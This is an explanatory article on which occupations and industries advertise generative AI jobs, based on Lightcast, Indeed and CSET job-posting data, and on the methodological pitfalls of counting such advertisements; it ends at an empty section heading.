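# Hiring for generative AI roles: which occupations and industries come first, and why software development leads

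## What a generative AI role is and how researchers count them

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, computer code, images or other content. Most of the systems employers ask about are large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. The best known is the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Employers soon began to mention such systems in their job advertisements. Some wanted people to build products on them, and others wanted marketers, analysts or programmers who could use them in their ordinary work.

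A generative AI role is a job whose advertisement mentions generative AI, a generative AI product or a skill specific to the technology. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) searched the job advertisements of 595 US public companies from 2022 to 2024. More than half of the generative AI roles they found were in computer and mathematical occupations, which include software developers and data scientists.

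This concentration affects how to read the early evidence on AI and employment, because much of it concerns the same workers. How researchers classify jobs and count advertisements partly determines what they conclude about whether employers wanted software workers to build AI systems or to use them, and whether findings about programmers apply to accountants or nurses.

### Occupations and industries

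US government statisticians sort jobs by what the worker does and by what the employer does. They use the Standard Occupational Classification for the first. It has four levels, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, from 23 major groups down to 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code. Software developers are 15-1252, where 15 is the major group for computer and mathematical occupations. Statisticians classify workers mainly by the work they perform, whatever their job title.

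Researchers classify employers using the North American Industry Classification System, which groups workplaces by their main activity. For example, a software developer who maintains a bank's payment app has occupation code 15-1252 and works in credit intermediation (industry code 522), part of the finance and insurance sector. A study by occupation would group an advertisement for her job with other computer work, while a study by industry would group it with advertisements for tellers and loan officers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 50,600 software developers in credit intermediation in May 2022, out of 1.53 million in the country.

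Some industry boundaries are surprising. Software publishers are in the information sector (number 51) with newspapers, because the Census Bureau treats creating any copyrighted product and bringing it to market as one kind of activity. A company that mainly processes card payments is in finance, even though its work is data processing. Gulati and colleagues class Amazon as a retailer.

The occupational codes now in use date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and a federal committee is revising them for 2028. A new occupation can be added only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect data on it. For now, new kinds of AI work fall under older codes, and researchers who want finer detail use private data.

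### Collecting the advertisements

Two companies supply most of that data. Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, has collected advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company writes a program for each site that regularly copies new advertisements. One job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast compares job title, company and location, and discards any match within 60 days as a duplicate. The whole process removes up to 80% of what the company collects. Lightcast still counts an advertisement six times if an employer posts it every day for a year on different sites.

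Software then tags each advertisement with an occupation, an employer, an industry and, on average, 13 skills. It uses the surrounding words to interpret ambiguous terms such as "AWS", which can mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Every month Lightcast applies its newest tags to the entire archive. When it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, it also tagged old advertisements. This keeps early years comparable with later ones, but a figure published in 2024 may not match the same figure calculated from the data today.

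The OECD paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The match was considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. Any claim about software work depends on the occupation and industry breakdowns, so small differences between occupations in the postings data deserve little trust.

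The other company, the job site Indeed, analyses the advertisements it hosts. Its research group, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), reported that nearly 5% of them mentioned AI or a related skill at the end of February 2026. The figure comes from the Indeed AI Tracker, which measures the percentage of advertisements containing at least one AI-related word from a list, averaged over seven days.

### Choosing the keywords

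The count depends on the list of search terms. No standard vocabulary for generative AI work existed, so Gulati and colleagues built a dictionary by reading advertisements and revising their terms as they went. It has generic terms ("generative AI", "conversational AI", "LLM", "large language model"), product names (ChatGPT, GPT-4, GitHub Copilot, Google Gemini, Anthropic Claude and others) and one job title, "prompt engineer", someone who writes instructions for a language model. They left out "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because both terms are older than generative AI and cover far more. For example, a bank hiring someone in 2019 to train a fraud detection model needed machine learning skills but not generative AI skills.

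The strict keyword list misses some relevant jobs. It leaves out an advertisement for an engineer who will adapt language models if the text says only "machine learning", and one for an office worker who will use ChatGPT daily if the text never mentions it. The researchers expect their count to be too low for this kind of reason. To check it, they calculated the percentage of 2024 advertisements with a keyword in each major occupation group. They compared these percentages with a national survey of workers' own use of generative AI and with exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work the technology could do or speed up. The correlations were 0.720 with the survey and 0.724 with the exposure scores, but the advertisement percentages were lower than the survey's. The list therefore ranks occupation groups fairly well but understates how much generative AI they use.

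The measured rate of adoption depends on the unit researchers count as well as the keywords they search for. Gulati and colleagues found keywords in 29,587 of 6.96 million advertisements, about 0.4%. Their main analysis groups the same advertisements into Lightcast's fine-grained job categories, such as "software engineers" or "DevOps engineers", and treats a whole category as having adopted generative AI if at least one advertisement in it contains a keyword. By that measure, 3,569 of 41,852 categories, or 8.5%, have adopted it.

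Many published series count AI skills of every kind. Lightcast lists over 350 AI skills in nine clusters, one of which is generative AI, as Hatton, Magrini and Milde (2025) explain in *The Generative AI Job Market*. The widely used series from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, counts any advertisement that mentions at least one AI skill from Lightcast's list, and Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* adds that the list changes every year. Indeed's tracker also pools "machine learning" and "data science" with "generative AI" and "Chat GPT", so it does not measure demand for generative AI alone. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, AI mentions in the tracker peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, because of demand for older machine learning skills. They then fell, and began to rise again in mid-2023 as generative AI spread.

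Word matching also produces simple errors. When Indeed Hiring Lab searched European job titles for "AI", it had to exclude Italy because "ai" is an ordinary Italian word meaning "to the".

### Builders and users

In a builder role, such as machine learning engineer, the worker makes or deploys AI systems. In a user role, the worker is expected to use generative AI for other work, such as marketing or ordinary programming. Keyword searches do not distinguish the two. Gulati and colleagues reproduce two advertisements that matched their keyword dictionary. In one, the drug company Lilly wants a designer who will use generative AI to produce design concepts, which is a user role. In the other, LexisNexis Risk Solutions wants a specialist who has created AI chatbots and worked with tools such as ChatGPT, which combines both kinds of role. Software jobs are especially hard to sort because a developer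 may write code with an AI assistant while building a chatbot into the company's product, and "LLM" in the advertisement could refer to either activity.

The most careful attempt to count only the people who build AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET argues that counts based on lists of skills combine these people with those who use AI in other jobs and those whose tasks it may change. CSET's earlier method had a different fault, because it counted whole occupations as AI work. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) replaced that method with one based on the duties in each job advertisement.

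Experts first labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand. For each one, they answered yes, maybe or no on whether the job contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems and on whether it requires technical AI skills. They included a job if the answer on contribution was yes, or if it was maybe and the answer on skills was yes. This rule includes a project manager on an AI development team but excludes a cloud database administrator.

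The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough rules, some based on keywords and some on a language model's reading of the text, and used them to label 50,000 more advertisements. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels. In a test on 108 advertisements that people had labelled by hand, the classifier identified 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged seven others. The test was small, and two in five of its advertisements were AI development jobs, compared with fewer than one in a hundred nationally. Wrongly flagged jobs could therefore make up a larger share of the national count than the test suggests.

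With this classifier, CSET finds 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States in 2025, about 0.8% of all job advertisements. From January 2010 to February 2026 it finds 1.6 million, compared with 80 million under the old occupation-based method. Job titles are a poor guide because 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers count as AI development jobs, but only 52% of those for data scientists do. Indeed's tracker put the share of advertisements that mention AI at 4.2% in December 2025, about five times CSET's figure for the year. The two use different collections of advertisements, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that most advertisements that mention AI are not for AI development jobs.

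### Mention rate and share

Two quite different percentages can both describe where AI jobs are. The mention rate, r, is the percentage of an occupation's own advertisements that name AI, or generative AI where a researcher counts that alone. The share, s, is the percentage of all such advertisements that come from one occupation. If w is an occupation's share of all advertisements of every kind, then for occupation o

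s_o = w_o r_o / sum(w_k r_k)

where the sum runs over all occupations k. The top of the fraction is the occupation's own mentions, and the bottom is everyone's.

The share of computer job advertisements that mention generative AI can rise while computer jobs' share of all advertisements mentioning it falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers publish 10,000 advertisements a year, 500 of them for computer jobs. In the first year, 12% of the computer advertisements (60) and 0.6% of the others (57) mention generative AI, so computer jobs account for 51% of the advertisements that mention it. In the second year, the rates rise to 15% (75) and 1.2% (114), and computer jobs' share falls to 40%.

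| Invented example | Advertisements | Mention rate, year 1 | Share of mentions, year 1 | Mention rate, year 2 | Share of mentions, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer jobs | 500 | 12% | 51% | 15% | 40% |
| All other jobs | 9,500 | 0.6% | 49% | 1.2% | 60% |

Computer employers ask for generative AI more often than before, and their lead in percentage points has grown. Their share of all mentions still fell from 51% to 40%, because their rate rose by a quarter while the rate elsewhere doubled. The share can also fall when neither rate changes. At the first year's rates, if computer jobs shrank from 5% to 4% of all advertisements, their share of mentions would fall from 51% to about 45%. This matters for the years after 2022, when employers cut back on software advertisements.

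Technology jobs can have the highest rate of AI advertisements even if most AI advertisements are for jobs in other fields. Hatton and colleagues report that 51% of AI advertisements are now for jobs outside information technology and computer science, up from 39% in 2019. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that advertisements for data and software work mention AI at the highest rates. Its study of job titles calls a title "AI-touched" if at least five advertisements under it in one quarter have AI in the employer's own wording of the title. In early 2026, 63% of such titles in the United States were outside tech. Each title counts once, however many advertisements use it, so this figure measures how widely the label has spread across titles, not the number of jobs.

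### What a mention can show

A job advertisement can mention AI for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. Indeed's Hiring Lab examined several hundred thousand advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained at least one of 591 AI keywords. Its researchers extracted the words around each mention, used software to group them into 27 themes, merged the themes into five categories and assigned each advertisement to the category that fitted best.

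The largest category, "core AI development and use", made up 52.1%. Another 13.6% concerned AI recruiting tools, with employers telling applicants that AI would help process their applications. About 1% were trucking advertisements that described AI matching drivers with loads. The two remaining categories, systems design and AI-powered services such as customer chatbots, together made up roughly 8%. Around a quarter fitted no theme, often because the employer had written little more than that it was an "AI-first company".

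The reasons job advertisements mention AI vary so much between occupations that raw mention rates may not be comparable. In food preparation, 95% of AI mentions concerned recruiting tools, and in nursing and medical technician jobs about 70% did. The nursing figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers' software counted some mentions of patient care as recruiting. In tech advertisements, the mentions were mostly about developing or using AI, as they were in more than 60% of the marketing, management and arts advertisements that mentioned it. This category doesn't separate builders from users, because it combines training a model with writing prompts for one. Searching for a narrow list of terms avoids many of the irrelevant matches that the word "AI" produces, but not necessarily all of them. For example, a restaurant advertisement that invites applicants to chat with a "conversational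 AI" assistant would match a term in Gulati and colleagues' list.

Job advertisements also don't measure hiring directly, and Lightcast describes its own data as a measure of "recruitment marketing". CSET points out that employers don't advertise every job, that they post some "ghost jobs" they don't intend to fill, and that they copy requirements from templates or add them to look up to date. Researchers who want to count workers therefore have to assume how advertisements relate to employment. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assume that AI development jobs make up the same share of an occupation's employees as of its advertisements, and estimate that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. No one has tested that assumption directly for AI jobs.

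People use AI in jobs whose advertisements never mentioned it, and many of them took those jobs before the tools existed. In an Indeed Hiring Lab survey, about 43% of US workers said they regularly used AI at work in 2025. At the end of that year, 4.2% of advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI.

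## Job advertisements by occupation

Employers first asked for generative AI skills in computing and data jobs, and in 2026 advertisements for these jobs still mention AI more often than those for other jobs. The occupations with the next most mentions changed from year to year. Mentions surged in advertisements for management consultants at the start of 2025, then rose quickly in marketing and human resources. By April 2026, nearly half of US software advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI.

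### Large US companies, 2022 to 2024

Gulati and colleagues provide the clearest data on generative AI alone. They found 29,587 advertisements for generative AI roles at 595 US public companies, spread across 214 detailed occupations, and 54.5% of them are in computer and mathematical occupations. The ten most common occupations in these companies' nearly seven million advertisements include retail salespeople, shop supervisors, customer service representatives and warehouse labourers, as well as software developers and data scientists, so computer jobs are unlikely to make up half of the total. Their share of the generative AI roles must therefore come largely from the high rate at which their advertisements mention generative AI.

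Gulati and colleagues' sample leaves out companies without a stock market listing, such as most start-ups and the big accounting and consulting partnerships. Three of these partnerships, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, are among the ten employers that Hatton and colleagues list as advertising most for generative AI. Gulati and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate the demand for consultants.

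The ranking of occupation groups based on job advertisements agrees fairly well with both a worker survey and predicted AI exposure, with correlations of about 0.72. But the comparison covers at most 23 major groups, and one extreme group, such as computer work, can produce much of a correlation that size. The correlations are therefore good evidence that computer jobs belong at the top, but weaker evidence about the order of the groups below them.

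Employers added generative AI to jobs that were already slightly more analytical before ChatGPT. The researchers took advertisements from January to October 2022 and compared jobs that would later mention generative AI with other jobs at the same company in the same occupation. On average, 2.9% of the skills listed in an advertisement were cognitive, such as problem solving, critical thinking, research and statistics. The share was 0.20 percentage points higher in jobs that would later adopt generative AI (p = 0.022), or about one extra cognitive skill for every 500 skills listed. The share of social skills, such as teamwork and negotiation, did not differ significantly. If the jobs that adopted generative AI later pay more or grow faster than others, some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

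Gulati and colleagues then followed the same jobs past ChatGPT's release. Cognitive skills' share of all listed skills did not change detectably. The share of social skills fell by 0.11 percentage points, or 3.4% of its average, relative to jobs that never mentioned generative AI. Employers still asked for social skills but added finance, human resources and legal skills, mostly to non-managerial jobs outside those departments. The researchers suggest that workers use generative AI to do administrative tasks they once passed to specialists. Advertisements can't confirm this because they don't record how staff divide the work. When the researchers left out all computer and managerial occupations, the fall in social skills was slightly larger, at 0.13 points, so this result does not depend on software jobs.

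### AI skills of every kind since 2010

Computer jobs had the highest share of advertisements mentioning AI skills long before generative AI existed. In *By Degree(s)*, Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta searched 427.6 million Lightcast advertisements from 2010 to 2024 for 349 AI skills. In computer and mathematical occupations, the share of advertisements mentioning these skills rose from 1.6% in 2010 to 12.3% in 2024. No other major occupational group was above 3.2% in 2024, and only four of them were above 2%: architecture and engineering, business and financial operations, management, and the sciences. Sales, office support and healthcare were all below 1%.

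Across all occupations, the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024, when there were nearly 628,000 such advertisements. Advertisements for computer jobs asked for these skills about three times as often as the average in 2010 and about seven times as often in 2024, even as AI skills spread to other work.

Some of that lead has little to do with AI as most people now understand it. The list of 349 skills includes Apache Spark, a tool for processing large amounts of data, and other technical skills that only computer staff are likely to need. The figures also depend on who is hiring. The overall rate dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 31% in 2024. Lightcast suggests that the rate dipped because large technology companies advertised fewer jobs, and a larger share of those they did advertise were in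 service and operations.

Computer work also leads among jobs that don't require a bachelor's degree. Galeano and colleagues found that 6.2% of computer advertisements asking for a high school diploma or a two-year associate degree also asked for an AI skill in 2024. At this education level, computer work was the only major group above the national average in both its mention rate and its growth. Among jobs requiring at least a bachelor's degree, seven groups were above average on both, so AI skills have spread beyond computing mainly in these jobs. In 2024 employers asked for AI skills in 4.7% of advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree and 0.5% of those requiring only a high school diploma.

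### From engineers to consultants, 2023 to 2025

At the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, 0.05% of US advertisements on Indeed included generative AI terms. That was five times the share four months earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but far below the 1.7% that mentioned AI of any kind. Of all AI advertisements at that point, 19% were in mathematics, which includes data science, and 12% were in software development. Information design, scientific research and industrial engineering followed, with 5% to 8% each. The shares for mathematics and software development had hardly changed since the start of 2019, when they were 21% and 11%, and generative AI was still too rare to affect them.

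By January 2024, about one job advertisement in 1,000 mentioned generative AI. Indeed Hiring Lab ranked job titles by their share of these advertisements. The top ten were mainly "makers" of the technology, including machine learning engineers (6.9%), data scientists (5.7%), and software engineers and architects. Management consultants had 0.2%.

A year later, consultants had overtaken engineers, with 12.4% of the advertisements mentioning generative AI. The share of all advertisements mentioning it had risen by 170% over the same twelve months, so the number of consultant advertisements mentioning it must have grown more than a hundredfold, unless the total number of advertisements changed a great deal. Indeed Hiring Lab traced the surge to a few large employers. That fits Lightcast's list of the ten biggest generative AI advertisers, which includes Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Cognizant.

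The surge came from so few employers that it is weak evidence about consultants in general. One large firm can move the national figure by itself if it adds a paragraph on generative AI to all its consultant advertisements. The surge is better evidence that clients were willing to pay for help with the technology. Consultants are also hard to sort into builders and users, because some deploy AI systems for clients and others advise managers on how to reorganise work around them.

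Engineers made up a smaller share of generative AI advertisements, although demand for them did not fall. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the percentage of advertisements that mentioned generative AI rose by 9.5 points to 29% for machine learning engineers and by 9 points to 18% for data scientists. For management consultants it was about 25% in January 2025. About seven in ten advertisements for machine learning engineers still did not mention generative AI, presumably because many of the jobs involved older uses of machine learning, such as forecasting or fraud detection.

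Technical jobs again ranked highest in the Lightcast data that Hatton and colleagues published in August 2025. Data scientists had 3,301 advertisements asking for generative AI skills, and machine learning engineers had 2,951. Solutions architects, who design computer systems to meet a business need, also ranked high, as did product managers and enterprise architects. Lightcast and Indeed define job titles differently and collect advertisements from different sites, so their figures for consultants can differ without either being wrong.

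### Mention rates in 2025 and 2026

Indeed's later figures by occupation count advertisements that mention any kind of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in January 2026 that nearly 45% of data and analytics advertisements mentioned AI in December 2025, the highest rate of any group. During 2025 the share rose from 8.4% to 14.9% in marketing and doubled from 4.4% to 8.8% in human resources. In accounting it was 6%.

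Most AI mentions in marketing advertisements concern developing or using AI. In human resources advertisements, Indeed Hiring Lab found that more than 40% concern AI-powered services and tools such as chatbots. A job advertised with the phrase "we use an AI-powered platform" may not require any AI skill, so the rise in AI mentions in human resources is less certain evidence of a change in the work than the marketing figures.

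For December 2025, Indeed's researchers reported only that at least 20% of advertisements in each of software development, IT systems and scientific research mentioned AI. Indeed Hiring Lab's snapshot for April 2026 put software development at more than 47%. Because the December figure is a minimum, the share for software development may have risen less over those four months than the apparent doubling.

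The 20% figure for December was a minimum for three groups, and software development ranked highest of the three, so its rate was probably above 20%. It also ranked below data and analytics, which puts its rate between 20% and 45%. The rise by April could have been anywhere from two or three points to 27 points.

The overall figures make the larger rise unlikely. Between December and April, the mention rate for all US jobs on Indeed rose 1.2 points, from 4.2% to 5.4%. If software development made up, say, 3% of all advertisements, a jump from 20% to 47% in that group would add about 0.8 points to the overall rate, two thirds of the increase. That would leave little for the many other office jobs in which mentions had been climbing. A December rate well above 20% for software development fits the overall figures better.

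A change in Indeed's method could also have raised the April figure, but there is little evidence of one. The researchers mentioned no change when they published it, and they compared the new overall rate with an earlier peak of 3.3% in 2022. Their August 2023 report gave the same figure for March 2022. Adding general terms to the keyword list after that report would probably have changed the old peak. The researchers could still have added newer terms, such as "agentic AI", without changing it, because employers hardly used them in 2022.

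The 47% therefore looks real, but it is a count of mentions and does not measure how many developers need AI skills. *Tech for Non-Tech Workers* (Tuohy-Farmer, Lowney and Hatton, 2026), which uses Lightcast's skill tags, reports that only 20% of IT jobs are AI jobs. Some of the gap arises because IT also includes support technicians and network administrators. Some must also come from software employers who describe themselves or their products as "AI" without requiring applicants to know anything about it.

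The most recent counts for autumn 2026 come from Australia. In October, advertisements naming AI skills on the job site SEEK were up 72.6% from a year earlier, while advertisements of all kinds were down 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The share of advertisements naming AI skills therefore rose by about 84%. Most of the mentions are still in information and communication technology, SEEK's chief economist Blair Chapman said in Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*, a report on the September data.

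Laws can also raise the share of job advertisements that mention AI. In July, Wilson (2026) reported in *Ontario* that this share had tripled in the province. Since January 2026, Ontario has required all but small employers to state in public advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. An advertisement that complies will be counted as mentioning AI whatever the job involves, so some of the increase may come from the law.

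### Advertisements outside technology

In Lightcast's data, the share of AI advertisements that are for technology jobs is still shrinking. Tuohy-Farmer and colleagues put the share for jobs outside technology at over 56% in March 2026, up from 39% in 2019. Hatton and colleagues reported a share of 51% in 2025.

These percentages cover all AI skills, and demand for generative AI skills at first followed a different pattern. Hatton and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2024, advertisements asking for generative AI skills grew ninefold in jobs outside IT and 35-fold in IT jobs. The IT figure excludes the specialist title of generative AI engineer, where they grew sevenfold. The starting numbers were very small, so the multiples are rough. Still, the multiple for ordinary IT jobs was almost four times that for jobs outside IT, so generative AI advertising must have become more concentrated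 in technology during its first two years, even as demand for AI skills in general spread to other fields. Gulati and colleagues' figure of 54.5% comes from almost exactly this period and may have been close to a peak, but no one has published a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026.

Job titles are a stricter test of whether AI has become part of a job, because an employer has to decide to put AI in the title. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 264 "AI-touched" titles in the United States in early 2022. The number fell to 159 a year later and reached 822 in early 2026, or 8.3% of all titles with at least five advertisements. The 2023 dip coincided with the fall in demand for older machine learning skills.

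Most of the 822 are jobs outside technology, and the researchers describe three main groups among the newcomers. The first consists of people who advise on AI or manage its introduction, such as account managers and operations managers. The second includes designers and marketers who make content with AI, and language specialists and voice actors hired to produce or check training data. The third consists of coaches, lecturers and corporate trainers who teach others to use the tools.

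Whether a job is outside technology is a poor guide to whether it is a user role, as the training data workers show. A linguist who writes example answers for a language model helps to build it, though she would not count as computer staff under any occupational code. Some technology workers are also users, such as a programmer who maintains a payroll system with a coding assistant.

Some of the titles also have little to do with a worker's own skills. Examples from the United States include a physical therapist job labelled "AI Documentation" and an estate agent job that comes with an "AI Lead System", which the employer seems to be offering as a benefit.

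### Agent skills

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing, running and correcting code. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney found over 86,000 US advertisements mentioning agent skills in Lightcast's data for 2025, more than 280% above the previous year. For comparison, CSET counted about 331,000 advertisements for AI development jobs in the same year.

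Technical occupations again lead in agent advertisements, with six of the top ten places, including AI engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers. The median salary in agent advertisements was $153,000, compared with $141,000 for AI jobs in general and $125,000 for IT jobs. Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, placed about 30% of agent advertisements but only 12% of all advertisements.

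Hatton and Lowney conclude that employers asking for AI agent skills are hiring people to build agents, and they expect demand for these skills to spread to marketing and operations, as it did for generative AI skills. The salaries and job titles support the first conclusion but don't prove it, because software developers are also among the heaviest users of agents. An advertisement asking for "experience with AI agents" could mean designing one for customers or supervising one that writes code, and Lightcast's skill tags don't distinguish between the two.

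Changes in vocabulary account for some of the growth. Advertisements mentioning "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" fell in Lightcast's data over the same year. Dynamic Business reported that in Australia, mentions of agentic AI on SEEK rose by 199% in the year to September 2026, while mentions of generative AI rose by 31%. Some employers must be asking for much the same skills under a newer name. Gulati and colleagues' dictionary has no term for agents, so an employer who wrote only "AI agents" would not appear in their count. This matters little in data that end in 2024, but the same list would miss much of the demand in 2026, and most of the missed demand would be in software.

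Employers advertise for AI skills much more often in existing occupations than in new ones. Hatton and Lowney report that in the first quarter of 2026 dedicated AI occupations accounted for only 0.3% of all advertisements and 7% of those with AI skills. The other 93% were for existing occupations, but these include technology jobs such as software developer and data scientist, so the 93% doesn't measure how far AI has spread beyond technology. Lightcast's figure for the share of AI advertisements outside technology is 56%. If the dedicated AI occupations all count as technology, about 37% of AI advertisements would be for established technology jobs.

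### Differences between countries

In September 2024 Indeed Hiring Lab compared the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI in the United States, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany and Spain. Data analytics had the highest share in all nine countries, ahead of software development. Its share in the United States was 5.1%, which was higher than in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and lower than in the other five. Software development was among the top five groups everywhere except Germany, and scientific research everywhere except Ireland.

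The share of advertisements that mention AI can be much higher in mathematics and data occupations than in software. Yanatma's *GenAI job postings rise across Europe*, which draws on Indeed's data, reports that 14.7% of mathematics advertisements in Ireland mentioned generative AI in March 2025, compared with 4.9% in software and 3.9% in media and communications. In India, almost 39% of data and analytics advertisements and 23% of software advertisements mentioned AI of any kind, according to Tech Observer's *AI job ads in India hit record share, Indeed data show*.

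US occupational codes put data scientists and software developers in the same major group, so findings that "computer and mathematical occupations" lead combine data work, a smaller field with very high rates, and software development, a larger field with lower ones. Data jobs probably come first because so many of them consist of building or adapting models. Software development also includes much work on websites, databases and business systems that needs no AI, although coding assistants can help with all of it. By April 2026 the US software rate had passed the level that data work had reached in December, but Indeed did not publish a new figure for data work, so it is unclear which was ahead that spring.

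Countries differ more below the top-ranked occupations. In September 2024, marketing advertisements often mentioned generative AI in Canada, Ireland and Spain, as did media and communications advertisements in the United Kingdom and the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab also compared mention rates with its own estimate of how many of an occupation's skills generative AI could take over. The correlation was 0.52 in the United States and ranged from 0.42 in Australia to 0.57 in France. Insurance and medical information (health records) had fewer mentions than the estimates predicted in most of the countries, as did accounting in three of them. Scientific research and architecture had more than predicted. The researchers suggest that regulation and missing infrastructure may have held back insurers and others, and that specialised tools such as image generators, which their estimates did not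 cover, may explain the extra mentions in creative fields.

Some of the variation is probably chance. Employers in smaller countries publish fewer advertisements, and when only one in several hundred mentions generative AI, a small occupation can easily have no mentions. In that month, only four occupational groups in the United States had none, compared with 13 in Canada and 22 in Australia.

The share of job advertisements that mention generative AI also depends on which employers a country has. By the end of March 2025, more than 0.7% of Irish advertisements mentioned it, compared with 0.33% in the United Kingdom, 0.23% in Germany and 0.21% in France. Pawel Adrjan, an economist at Indeed, attributes Ireland's lead to the many multinational technology companies with European operations there.

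Job titles show the movement beyond technology in Europe as well. Indeed Hiring Lab's counts of AI-touched titles for early 2026 were:

| Country | AI-touched titles | Percentage of all titles | Percentage outside technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 822 | 8.3% | 63% |
| Germany | 288 | 4.2% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 2.7% | 54% |
| France | 138 | 3.3% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 84 | 2.2% | 58% |
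| Spain | 81 | 2.3% | 36% |

The first column favours large countries because a title needs five advertisements to qualify. The percentages are safer to compare, though a rare title in a small market can still miss the threshold. Spain is the only country where most AI-touched titles are in technology. In August 2023 it also had the highest rate of AI advertisements of any kind among the countries Indeed tracked, at 3.8%, but this early lead evidently did not bring an early spread of AI hiring to other occupations.

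## Job advertisements and company surveys by industry

Gulati and colleagues found 29,587 generative AI job advertisements at US public companies. Retailers posted 29.4% of them, the largest share of any industry, and information technology companies posted 19.2%. Retail ranks first because the researchers class Amazon as a retailer, although it also runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and develops its own AI models.

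### Amazon and the retail figure

The 29.4% is retail's share of all generative AI advertisements. It cannot be the share of retail advertisements that mention generative AI, because the sample has almost seven million advertisements. If retailers had published even a tenth of them, and 29.4% of those mentioned generative AI, retail alone would have more than 200,000 such advertisements, about seven times the total for all industries.

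The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), covered 378 companies up to November 2023. Information technology companies had the largest share, at 25%, as most people would expect. The later version covers 595 companies up to the end of 2024. The number of generative AI advertisements rose from 6,522 to 29,587 between the two versions, so the newer ranking mostly reflects 2024. One very large employer that began to advertise heavily that year could have changed the order, although the added companies may also have contributed.

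Amazon's classification as a retailer also weakens one of the study's checks. To test whether the relative decline in social skills came only from companies that make AI or advise on it, the researchers left out the information sector and professional services, which removed 152 of the 595 companies. The decline barely changed (0.106 percentage points instead of 0.111). But this test still included Amazon, one of the largest AI producers. The researchers' other test, which drops computer and managerial jobs at every company, does not have this problem.

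The restriction to public companies also affects the ranking. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, which were still raising money from private investors in 2025, according to the timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Their absence probably removes few advertisements, because both were much smaller employers than Amazon, but nearly all the missing jobs would have been close to AI development. The exclusion of accounting partnerships affects the totals more. Both gaps make technology and professional services look smaller relative to retail.

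### Mention rates by sector

Retail ranks near the bottom by mention rate. Stanford HAI used Lightcast data to calculate the percentage of job advertisements in each US sector that asked for at least one AI skill of any kind. The table shows eight of the 15 sectors.

| Sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.82% | 13.22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4.41% | 6.49% |
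| Finance and insurance | 3.27% | 5.33% |
| Manufacturing | 3.35% | 4.66% |
| Educational services | 2.03% | 2.42% |
| Retail trade | 1.04% | 1.67% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 0.81% | 1.26% |
| Administrative support and waste services | 0.35% | 0.46% |

The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills was about eight times as high in the information sector as in retail. Most retail advertisements are for shop, warehouse and delivery work, so even thousands of AI engineering jobs at one company barely raise that sector's share. But those jobs can make up most of a count of generative AI advertisements, because such advertisements are rare in every industry.

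The information sector's lead is growing. Its rate rose by 5.4 percentage points in a year, while professional services and finance each gained about 2.1. Rates grew proportionally faster only in company headquarters, real estate and wholesale trade, which all started below 2%. Lightcast's figures by occupation also showed that a growing share of AI advertisements are for jobs outside technology. The two trends are compatible if information companies now ask for AI skills in their sales, marketing and management jobs too.

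These rates cover far more than generative AI. In 2025, about 2.6% of all US job advertisements listed an AI skill, but only 0.41% listed one from Lightcast's generative AI group. The chart leaves out five sectors, including health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants, where AI skills are probably scarce.

### The largest advertisers

Hatton and colleagues list the ten companies with the most generative AI advertisements in Lightcast's data: Amazon, Accenture, Deloitte, Meta, KPMG, Google, PwC, Cognizant, Capital One and Apple. They see the mix of technology, consulting and financial companies as a sign that adoption is spreading across industries.

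The list is weak evidence for that. Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple are technology companies. Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Cognizant advise other businesses on technology or install it for them. Only Capital One, a bank, mainly uses technology to run a different kind of business. The ten include no hospital group, manufacturer of ordinary goods or traditional retailer.

Hatton and colleagues suggest that the consultancies are positioning themselves to help clients adopt AI. If so, some of the generative AI work done for banks, insurers and retailers appears in the data as hiring by professional services, and a sector can adopt the technology without advertising any jobs itself. The ranking is also based on the number of advertisements, which favours employers that recruit in large numbers, so a small software company could mention generative AI in every advertisement and still be far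 from the top ten.

### What companies report using

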